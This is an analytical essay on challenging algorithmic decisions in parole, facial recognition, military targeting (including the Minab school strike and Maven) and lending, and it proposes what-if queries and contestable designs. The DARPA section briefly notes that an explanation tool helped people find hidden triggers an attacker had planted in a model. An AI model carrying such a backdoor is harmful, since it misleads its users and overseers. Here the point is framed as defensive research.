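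ProPublica reports that a new Louisiana law replaces much of the parole board's discretion with a risk score called TIGER, which prevents thousands of prisoners from getting early release. The score depends on facts that prisoners cannot change and ignores their efforts to reform. So even if the state explains the score well, a prisoner whose file is accurate has no error to contest and no way to improve the score.

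### Facial recognition matches

Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a database and returns a ranked list of similar faces. In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre found no match for an image from the security footage, so detectives sent the footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then picked his photograph from sets of six, and prosecutors charged him.

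Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items of information about the search. Prosecutors supplied two of them, the matching photograph with its score and the first ten candidates on the list. The trial judge refused to order the rest, reasoning that the employees had identified Arteaga and the software had only suggested a photograph to show them.

The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) reversed that decision. Prosecutors had to disclose the remaining items, including:

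- the name, version and source code of the software
- its error rates
- the original photograph and any edited copies used in the search
- details of the database
- the analyst's notes and qualifications

The court reasoned that if the software had suggested the wrong man, the employees would have chosen from photographs that did not include the robber. The software's other candidate matches might also point to someone else. The court did not exclude the employees' identifications, but it wanted Arteaga to have the means to challenge them.

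Only one of the 13 items, a list of the facial measurements the software uses and their weights, resembles an explanation of the match. Most of the others concern how reliable the search was. That emphasis seems right, because evidence of a high error rate on blurred images could help Arteaga far more than knowing that the software relied on the shape of his jaw.

The ruling came too late to help Arteaga. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial. He pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children, so no court ever tested the match. New Jersey's public defenders told the outlet that prosecutors in other cases were also failing to hand over the information.

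#### The ruling in State v. Miles

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *State v. Tybear Miles*, the case of a man charged with murder after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in nearby security footage as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. Police ran the profile picture through facial recognition, which returned Miles among other possible matches and ranked him eighth out of ten in one search. People who knew him later identified him in footage from before the shooting, but no witness identified him as the gunman.

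The trial judge had ordered prosecutors to disclose the same 13 items as in Arteaga's case. The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously rejected an automatic checklist. Prosecutors must identify the software and disclose how they used it, which the court expects to be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. They don't have to disclose source code or other trade secrets unless the defendant shows a particular need for them. Miles's lawyer had told the court that the source code might not help.

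This division is reasonable because a defence lawyer can use a lower-ranked match or an edited photograph without being a programmer. But a defendant may not know that the code matters until an expert has examined it. The court also left it to the trial judge to decide what happens if prosecutors fail to produce the information, the problem that defeated Arteaga.

Michael King, a biometrics expert, told the court that these systems find similar faces and do not establish that two photographs show the same person. Police may also set a low threshold so that the list of candidates is always full. The Innocence Project (2025), which works to free wrongly convicted people, and other groups argued in the case that unrestricted use of the technology has led to many misidentifications.

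### Should criminal courts use only models that people can follow?

Rudin and colleagues argue that courts do not need secret or complicated models to predict reoffending. They cite studies on several datasets in which interpretable models, using little more than age and the number of past crimes, were as accurate as black-box models. A judge could memorise some of these models and work out a score without a calculator.

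Suppose a model gives 2 points to anyone under 25 and 1 point for each past arrest, up to 3 points for arrests, and classes anyone with 4 or more points as high-risk. A 23-year-old with two recorded arrests scores 4. If one of those arrests belongs to someone else, the correct score is 3, so the defendant can prove both that the file is wrong and that the mistake changed the result. If the file lists five arrests and one is false, the score is 5 either way, so the defendant knows that correcting the error would not help. Rodríguez needed other prisoners' files to find out whether the answer to question 19 affected his result.

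One objection to simple models is that they may be less accurate. The studies that Rudin and colleagues cite are good evidence against this for predictions of reoffending, but they don't show that a formula simple enough to memorise could recognise a face. Defendants challenging a facial recognition match will still depend on error rates and on disclosure of how police ran the search.

Companies also object that they would not invest in new tools if they had to reveal how the tools work. Rudin and colleagues accept that COMPAS took years of research and that protecting such work seems reasonable, but they think academics would develop equally good models at no cost to the courts. Wexler's *Life Liberty Trade Secrets* argues that courts should not recognise a special right to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. In Washington Monthly, she recommends protective orders, which let the defence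 examine a secret but punish anyone who leaks it. The makers of STRmix, a program that analyses DNA evidence, already give defendants access to its source code on these terms, and they claim 54 per cent of the American market.

Access to a program's code can reveal faults that no defendant would have known to look for. After a federal judge ordered New York City to disclose the code of its DNA program to one defendant, expert witnesses found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors.

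Without access to the formula, even researchers have to guess how a risk score works. When Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct COMPAS from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, its scores did not seem to fall in a straight line with age, although Northpointe's documentation implied that they did. Each extra year appeared to lower the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to the age of about 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. If so, a well-known analysis by journalists, which found that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of the same sex with similar records, rested on a false assumption about age. But Rudin and colleagues cannot confirm their reconstruction, because only Northpointe can see the formula.

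Rudin and colleagues also found many people with long criminal records and low risk scores, and could not tell whether these were mistakes. An open formula would make such mistakes easier to find, but someone would still have to look for them. The researchers mention a case in which an error in a transparent scoring system led to the release of a dangerous person, who committed a murder while on bail.

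## What can explanations correct in military decisions?

People near a military target usually don't know that anyone has chosen it, and the evidence is often classified. They therefore can't usually do what a prisoner can, which is read his file and complain about a wrong answer in it. Nobody can reverse a strike, so someone on the attacking side has to catch any mistake beforehand. Afterwards, investigators can only find out what went wrong so the military can repair its data and procedures, compensate survivors and hold people responsible.

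### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme on explanations from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe its two kinds of intended user. One was an intelligence analyst who gets recommendations from software that searches huge collections of images and video, and who must decide which recommendations to pursue. The other was an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions and needs to know when they are likely to fail.

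Eleven teams built systems using three broad strategies. Some altered neural networks so that their parts matched concepts people could name. Raytheon BBN's system, for example, could report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. Others built models whose structure people could read. Still others experimented on a finished model from outside, as LIME does. Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts to see how the model's output changed, then turned the results into a narrative. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

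The evaluation plan compared four conditions: a system with its explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. Researchers measured whether users were satisfied, could predict the system's behaviour, did their task better and knew when to trust the system. The plan listed finding and correcting errors only as "extra credit". Many of the early tests used video games, driving simulators or public image collections.

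Turek, who worked at DARPA, summarises the programme's user studies in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. About 10,800 of the roughly 12,700 participants worked unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small tasks. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only if the task was difficult enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Turek also concluded that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong.

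That last conclusion conflicts with many civilian experiments, in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. Turek gives no figures for the conclusion, so it is hard to weigh against those experiments. One of the programme's own studies shows that understanding a system is different from catching its errors. Radiologists who saw explanations based on similar cases were better at predicting the algorithm's answer about a collapsed lung than at predicting whether the patient had one. An analyst with the same skill could predict that the software would label a building an arms depot without knowing whether it was one.

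Developers benefited more clearly. One team used an explanation method to check which parts of a picture a classifier had relied on, and raised the classifier's accuracy on similar-looking aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent. With another tool, people were better than the automated detectors of the time at finding hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a model. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), from the Charles River Analytics team, concluded that explanations must be closely tailored to the situation. A tool that helps someone debug a classifier may therefore be useless to an officer approving a strike.

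Hardly anyone has tested whether explanations help people correct military decisions, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether they help military staff reject a bad target. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that testing with people is rare across the whole field. Civilian experiments are the best guide for now, although their participants did not have commanders pressing them for more targets.

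### What the law requires before an attack

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, applies to AI as to any other means of warfare. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), those who use force must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a test called proportionality.

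Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, stresses that the duties to take precautions and constant care come before the proportionality test and continue during it. The order matters because planners who mistake a school for a naval building will expect few or no civilian deaths. They will then weigh the military advantage against the wrong estimate of civilian harm, however carefully they do it.

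The Red Cross is more concerned with how people use the software than with the software itself. In *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, Zhou and Greipl (2024) call for limits on how decision-support systems are designed and used, so that people still make the legal judgments about force. ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) argues that protecting civilian infrastructure depends less on technical performance than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgment. An explanation can help if it points an officer to a fact the officer then verifies.

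DARPA's Turek also expects commanders to use explanations to justify actions they have taken, and lists after-action reviews as one occasion for explanations. But even a faithful explanation would not justify a strike based on wrong information.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian harm in war, counted at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. A preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States was responsible.

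The school building was once part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. The images also showed three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used that data to set the coordinates. When such data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with newer images.

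US Senator Kaine (2026) cites public reports that an analyst questioned the entry as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating the building as a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that staff missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share information properly.

CNN's sources described a second set of warnings, according to a report from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). Both of the military's target databases carried warnings that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use, but senior commanders disregarded them to save time. Analysts were under pressure to supply targets, so they first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged, some of which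 relied on ten-year-old information.

The number of targets made checking harder. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. If an analyst needed two hours to check one target, checking 460 a day would take 115 analysts working eight-hour days. Planners had chosen many of the targets long before the war, but those most needed to be checked again.

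#### Was AI to blame?

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines surveillance, intelligence and logistics data so that commanders can plan strikes in one program. The Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance during the planning, and that the American version ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. This reporting does not establish that Maven suggested the school, and a former senior defence official told the newspaper that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list.

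Officials told The New York Times that the inquiry had looked at AI and other software, and that the mistake was more likely an ordinary human one. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, but would have selected this base in advance. A similar error happened in 1999, long before Maven, when the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of an arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

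But these accounts of Minab date from March, when the inquiry had barely started. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays their account, but its headline overstates it, because AI was one cause among several and the Pentagon had published no findings. Over-reliance doesn't necessarily mean that Maven miscalculated anything. Officers may have skipped a check because the program worked so fast, or assumed that any target it displayed was up to date.

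Palantir and Anthropic declined to comment to the Washington Post in March. Palantir has since said there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had also said that humans always decide what to shoot. Human approval does not rule out an AI contribution, since a person can approve a bad recommendation.

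### Would a feature attribution have exposed the error?

Suppose a model did rank the school as a target. In this invented example, the model scores sites from 0 to 100, and a typical site scores 20. The school scores 90 because the label "naval facility" adds 45 points and being close to other Guard buildings adds 25. This breakdown could describe exactly how the model computed the score.

An officer who saw the attribution would learn that the score depended heavily on the military label, and so would have a reason to check it. But such a label would count heavily for almost every site on the list, so the attribution would not make this one stand out. It would also leave out the label's age, unless the developers had made age a feature. Leo, whose lender refused him over a debt he no longer owed, could recognise the error if he saw the figures. The parents in Minab also had the knowledge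 to spot the error, since they knew the building was a school, but nobody was going to show them the explanation.

If the site instead came straight from an old list that people had compiled, there was no model output to explain.

A dated target entry next to a recent satellite image would have been more useful. An officer could have seen in minutes that the label was older than the fence and the sports field. Albergotti reports that the military has software that looks for changes between satellite images, but that reviewers normally ask for it only after they notice something odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for it here. It might have caught the error if it had been used routinely.

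### The records an investigator would need

A record of how the military chose and approved the target differs from an explanation of a recommendation. Staff and software have to save it at the time, and it covers the people as well as the model. For Minab, the useful records would be:

| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Every version of the target entry, with the date and source of each label and image | Whether anyone had updated the information, and why Central Command received the old version |
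| Analysts' notes and the replies to them | Who read the 2019 concern, and why they revalidated the target |
| Database warnings and who dismissed them | Whether the officers who chose the target knew that its entry needed checking |
| Maven's inputs, outputs and software version | Whether Maven suggested or ranked the school, or only displayed a target people had already chosen |
| What reviewers opened and when they approved the target | Whether they checked the site or only signed it off |
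| A feature attribution | Which inputs raised the school's rank, if a model ranked it |

The attribution comes last because it would matter only if Maven's records showed a model had ranked the school. Even then, an investigator with the saved inputs and the same model version could change the label to "school", rerun the model and see whether the site dropped off the list. Without the saved inputs and that model version, an explanation produced months later might describe updated software working on corrected data.

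Claude's part would need a different check. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents for Maven. No public report establishes that Claude handled the file on the base, but if it had summarised that file, an investigator could compare the summary with the documents and see whether Claude had left out the analyst's note. Any reasons Claude gave afterwards would be much weaker evidence.

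### The Pentagon inquiry

Central Command does hold some of this information. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that the military completed two quick assessments within a week of the strike. It then opened an independent investigation, and the investigators interviewed service members and submitted their findings to Central Command in April. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources said that this assessment would not have determined who was at fault, but investigators could have used it as evidence.

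A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the investigation replaced the third assessment because it needed to be independent of the agencies involved in the strike. The official attributed the delay since April to the number of possible failures, some of which went back years.

Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) notes that governments must investigate possible war crimes by their own forces and make full reparation for violations, including compensation and rehabilitation. The victims' families have no practical way to examine the evidence, so Congress is one of the few forums, in Bovens's sense, that can question the military on their behalf. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school. In July Kaine sent the defence secretary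 seven questions, including how analysts can report doubts about a target and why the school stayed on the list, but none was about how a model weighed its inputs.

According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. The delay also affects people near other targets with old entries. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used that information to avoid another mistake.

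## What would give people the means to correct a decision?

A description of the model would not have shown that the target entry in Minab was out of date, or that Leo had repaid his car loan. Freiesleben and colleagues proved how little standard explanations reveal about an individual decision. They think three kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision: a wrong entry in the person's record, a relevant fact the model never considered, and disagreement among equally good models. A wrong entry or a missing fact can be a strong ground for reversal, but disagreement among models is weaker evidence than they suggest.

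### A wrong record

A lender's records can be wrong because an applicant has changed jobs, a credit history lists the same debt twice, or a search of court records returned a judgment against someone with the same name. Applicants usually know only the details they entered themselves, so they have little chance of spotting errors in the rest.

To overturn a refusal on this ground, an applicant has to prove that the record is wrong and that the correct record would change the decision. Leo can prove the error with his loan statement. To find out whether it mattered, someone has to run the model again on altered input, which is called a what-if query:

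| Query | Income | Debt | Score | Decision (pass mark 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record on file | £30,000 | £20,000 | 40 | Refuse |
| The record without the repaid £12,000 car loan | £30,000 | £8,000 | 60 | Approve |
| If the car loan had been only £6,000 | £30,000 | £14,000 | 50 | Refuse |

One query is enough to show that Leo was refused the loan because of the error. If the car loan had been only £6,000, the same kind of query would have shown that correcting his file would not help. Glenn Rodríguez had to search other prisoners' assessments to find out whether correcting question 19 would help him.

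### A fact the model left out

A model's output depends only on a fixed list of features, while a person can also consider other facts that turn up. For example, a professor who suspects a student of cheating can look at the student's drafts and handwritten notes, which aren't available to software that reads only the submitted answers. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if considering them would change the correct decision. The borrower who had repaid late while seriously ill in hospital may have had evidence of this kind, since her record of late payment was accurate but left out the illness.

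Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, 40 of them would repay, and the lender approves anyone more likely than not to repay. It refuses all 100 and is wrong about 40. Then it learns that 30 of them have secure jobs, and that 24 of those 30 would repay, compared with 16 of the other 70. If it approves the 30 and refuses the 70, it wrongly approves 6 and wrongly refuses 16, for a total of 22 errors.

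Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the lender's estimates are the best possible. But the result can fail if the lender's cut-off is above 50 per cent. Suppose the lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment, and 170 of 200 similar applicants would repay. It approves everyone and makes 30 wrong decisions. New information then splits the applicants into two groups of 100, with 95 who would repay in one and 75 in the other. The lender now refuses the riskier group and makes 5 + 75 = 80 wrong decisions. Its cut-off implies that a bad loan costs it four times as much as a wrong refusal, so the new information still saves it money, but 75 people who would have repaid lose their loans. Letting applicants add facts to their files is therefore safer for them than letting the lender collect whatever it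 likes.

Applicants will send only the facts that help them, and the lender usually has no data on how much a given fact changes the risk. So the applicant has to persuade a person, and the result depends partly on negotiation.

### Equally good models that disagree

Because training is partly random, the lender might have ended up with a model that was just as accurate overall but approved Leo. This is called predictive multiplicity.

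Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way and runs the file of an applicant called Priya, which contains no errors, through all of them. Thirty approve her and 70 refuse. If approval is the correct decision for someone with her features, 70 models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30 of the 100 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 0.30 chance of error. If q is the share of models that approve her, then

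$$\Pr(\text{error})\ge\min(q,\,1-q)$$

The smaller of two shares that add up to 1 is at most one half, so the bound alone can never show that a decision is more likely to be wrong than right.

The bound also doesn't establish that Priya's own refusal was wrong. It measures how unreliable the lender's method is for her, but not whether the method's mistakes are approvals or refusals. If refusal is correct, the 30 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved her, and the model that refused her was right.

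The bound can miss errors too. If all 100 models reject Kenji because they learned from the same biased hiring records, the bound is zero. A small set of models also tends to understate disagreement. If half of all possible models would approve an applicant, a lender that trained only two would find that they agree half the time, and its estimate of the bound would average 0.25 instead of 0.5. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw the models at random and without regard to the applicant's file, which would stop a lender from picking models that agree.

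A split like Priya's is still a good reason for a person to examine the case. Sometimes the models disagree because all their estimates are close to the cut-off. If the estimates are widely spread, the models have learned little about people like her, and a fact missing from their data could matter a lot.

### Letting people question the model

A single query is enough for Leo because he knows what to ask. Huang and Grote propose allowing several queries for people who don't. Kyle Behm might have suspected that his personality test and his race had both counted against him, and with repeated queries he could have checked each. The employer would also no longer be able to pick the least troublesome counterfactual, because Behm would choose the questions.

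*Beyond Explanation* proposes a fuller procedure. People could ask for access within 30 days of an unfavourable decision and make up to 50 queries on a test version of the system. They would see scores, confidence intervals and percentiles, but not the model's internal workings or its training data. The institution would have to use the version of the model that made the decision, and losing that version would count against the institution.

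Stewart invents the example of Maria, a 58-year-old whose job application scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This result would not get her the job, but it would entitle her to an appeal in which the employer had to justify the difference. Other grounds would include a change that moves someone by more than 15 percentile points.

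These rules depend on regulators listing the changes that should not affect a score, such as the format of a name. Without such a list, almost anyone could find grounds for appeal, because even legitimate changes in a score, such as a lender's response to more debt, would count. The limit of 50 also means that one person can test every combination of at most five suspect features.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already entitle people to some of this. The right to express a point of view could include sending new facts, and "meaningful information" about a decision could include answers to what-if queries. The Court of Justice suggested a counterfactual explanation for CK, which gives some support to this reading, but it did not say that she could choose which data to change.

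### Gaming, secrecy, cost and effort

An applicant who learns how a model responds could change what the lender sees without becoming more likely to repay. Huang and Grote warn that privileged people are better placed to do this, which could deepen inequality. The risk of such gaming is small when someone is correcting a record. Leo can type in any debt, but he still needs the loan statement to get his record corrected. The risk is greater for details that nobody checks. For fraud detection and national security, Stewart would let only licensed representatives or regulators run the tests.

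An institution such as a lender could also cheat by making the test version of its system behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did when they programmed their engines to pass emissions tests. To counter this, Stewart proposes surprise audits with unusual queries, and logs that show whether the system handles tests differently.

Privacy and trade secrets are the strongest reasons for a limit, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. But even with a limit for each person, 1,000 refused applicants working together could collect 50,000 answers. Stewart also wants applicants to share their results to reveal patterns of discrimination, which would weaken the limit further. A regulator could instead collect the results without publishing them.

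The cost is uncertain. Stewart expects the testing system to add less than 10% to the cost of deployment, based on the $5 to $10 it costs to handle a credit report dispute and the €15 to €50 it costs to answer a request for personal data. These are costs of existing procedures, not of running queries, and they leave out the staff time needed for serious reviews. Training many models to measure disagreement would add to the cost. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if an institution can't afford to support challenges, it may be wrong to automate the decision at all.

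The effort required of the affected person may be a bigger obstacle. Huang and Grote compare that person to a patient with a headache, who knows their own habits better than anyone but not which one is causing the pain. Behm knew about his bipolar disorder but might not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore propose providing caseworkers who know the system and have seen earlier disputes. Stewart proposes that the institution run a standard set of 10 to 15 queries on request and report the results in plain language, with publicly funded help for complicated cases.

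Neither proposal includes a trial on real applicants. The nearest precedent is American fair housing testing, in which investigators pose as applicants to see whether landlords treat them differently. It has operated since 1968, but the testers are usually trained professionals rather than tenants who were refused.

### Models that people can follow

People can use an interpretable model to answer their own questions. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She also argued that these simpler models often lose little or no accuracy when the data has meaningful features.

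Besides the large decision tree that favoured bigger loans, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a short one on the German credit data, with at most three questions, and tested both on 200 applicants. The short tree was right about 73 per cent of the time, five points more than the large one. It also refused only 10 of the 140 good borrowers, while the large one refused 37. But the large tree was a deliberate example of a model that fitted its training data too closely, so this does not show that a short tree would match the best black box. The short tree was also only about three points more accurate than approving everyone.

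Predictive multiplicity strengthens Rudin's case. Freiesleben and colleagues note that when several models are equally accurate, developers can choose among them for other reasons, including how easy they are to interpret. If a lender had 100 equally accurate models, including a simple one, it would have little excuse for picking one that nobody can follow.

Interpretable models have the longest record of use among the alternatives to better explanations, for example in scoring systems for bail. They would help Leo see how his debt affected the decision, but not that the debt on file is wrong. Like other models, they also can't use facts that aren't among their inputs.

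### Systems that argue, justify or invite challenge

In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues want people to be able to argue with the system and have it revise its decision. Their example is a lender that requires continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant would learn from a feature attribution that her career break counted against her. If she could see the rule, she could object that it penalises parental leave.

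In computational argumentation, software stores claims as arguments that attack or support one another, and calculates which ones survive. Suppose the lender argues that the applicant's employment was not continuous, and she answers that the break was parental leave. Her argument defeats the lender's unless the lender can defeat hers, for example by showing that the dates don't match. If she wins, the lender can add an exception to the rule, which also helps other applicants who have taken parental leave. Leofante and colleagues cite working examples of components of such a system, such as a tool that lets people switch off the parts of a text classifier that rely on irrelevant words, but they leave a complete system to future work.

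In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that institutions should state the norms behind a system as well as how it works. They designed two sample information sheets for a program that rates jobseekers' chances of finding work. Austria's employment agency had planned to use the program, but the plan was halted in 2020. One sheet gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm someone, and the other lists the ethical principles that guided the developers. If an institution says it ignores race, people can hold it to that standard when its decisions seem biased.

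The sheets would not help Leo much, because they contain general principles rather than the rule the lender applied to his debts. Kolářová and Schmude have not tested the designs, and they acknowledge that a justification can satisfy its reader without being true. In the closest experiment they cite, from 2019, people in a local community chose the priorities of a food donation program and became more willing to accept decisions that sent the food elsewhere. This is evidence that involving people increases acceptance, but it doesn't show that involving them corrects errors.

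Other researchers want developers to plan for challenges from the start. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) drew five features and six working practices from earlier literature. The features include human review on request and tools for outside scrutiny. One of their most useful suggestions is to run each decision through a second system outside the institution's control and have a person review the case if the two results differ. A review could then begin before the applicant had to complain. They present the framework as a starting point for testing.

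Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose a score from 0 to 1 for how well a system supports challenges:

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{p=1}^{8}\lambda_p\,\frac{s_p}{s_p^{\max}}$$

Here s_p is the system's mark on one of eight properties, such as explainability or ease of complaint, s_p^max is the highest possible mark, and λ_p is the property's weight. The paper's example is a hospital system that reads chest X-rays. Patients cannot challenge it or formally appeal, yet it scores 0.551. Explainability has a weight of 0.30, so replacing the heat maps with an interpretable model would add 0.15 to the score, while letting patients bring challenges would add only 0.06.

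Moreira and colleagues' formal definition of contestability includes the success rate of the group that succeeds least often, but their contestability score leaves that rate out. A hospital that rejected every complaint could therefore score well. They assigned the marks in their example themselves and acknowledge that such assessments are subjective.

### A review that can change the result

This evidence helps only if someone has to act on it, as Rodríguez discovered. A reviewer needs the power to correct the file, rerun the model and reverse the decision. The reviewer should also read the person's evidence before seeing the model's recommendation, because people who see a wrong suggestion first often follow it.

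Reviewers also need standards that applicants can read in advance. Stewart calls for published criteria and a record of past rulings, so that similar cases get similar answers. A lender could publish rules such as these:

| What the applicant shows | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|
| The record is wrong, and the corrected record passes | Reverse the refusal |
| The model left out a relevant fact | Decide the case afresh and give written reasons |
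| The result changes with something that should not matter | Reverse the refusal unless the lender can justify the difference |
| Equally good models disagree | Examine the case in person and invite further evidence |

Many people will need someone to represent them. In the resolved cases Stewart collected, every government agency obtained at least some evidence about the system, while 9 of the 32 private litigants with the fewest resources got none. Leofante and colleagues cite proposals for representatives and group complaints. Kolářová and Schmude add that institutions must look for errors themselves, because people stop paying attention when the whole burden falls on them, as they have with website cookie notices.

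Finally, the institution has to repair the fault for everyone it affected. Suppose Leo's repaid loan stayed on file because a data feed from one car finance company had stopped reporting closed accounts. The lender could find 400 refused applicants with loans from that company, check which loans were closed, and rerun the corrected files. If 90 now passed, it could send offers to all 90, most of whom would never have complained. Automated decisions have an advantage here, because a lender can rerun 400 files in minutes, while a loan officer couldn't repeat 400 old judgments in exactly the same way.

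### What affected people want from a review

Researchers have rarely asked people what kind of review they want. Kolářová and Schmude cite a 2023 study by Lyons, Miller and Velloso, which reported that people preferred human to algorithmic review. Participants in the experiment about Kim's loan also gave higher ratings to review by a new person. Some social media users in Myers West's survey did not even get instructions or a reply.

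People affected by a decision seem to want to know whether it was right, as well as how the system reached it. Kolářová and Schmude cite research that lists fairness, informed consent and ethics among their main concerns. Kolářová and Schmude still consider three questions open: which ways of challenging a decision people prefer, what information helps them most, and how to measure whether a challenge has succeeded.
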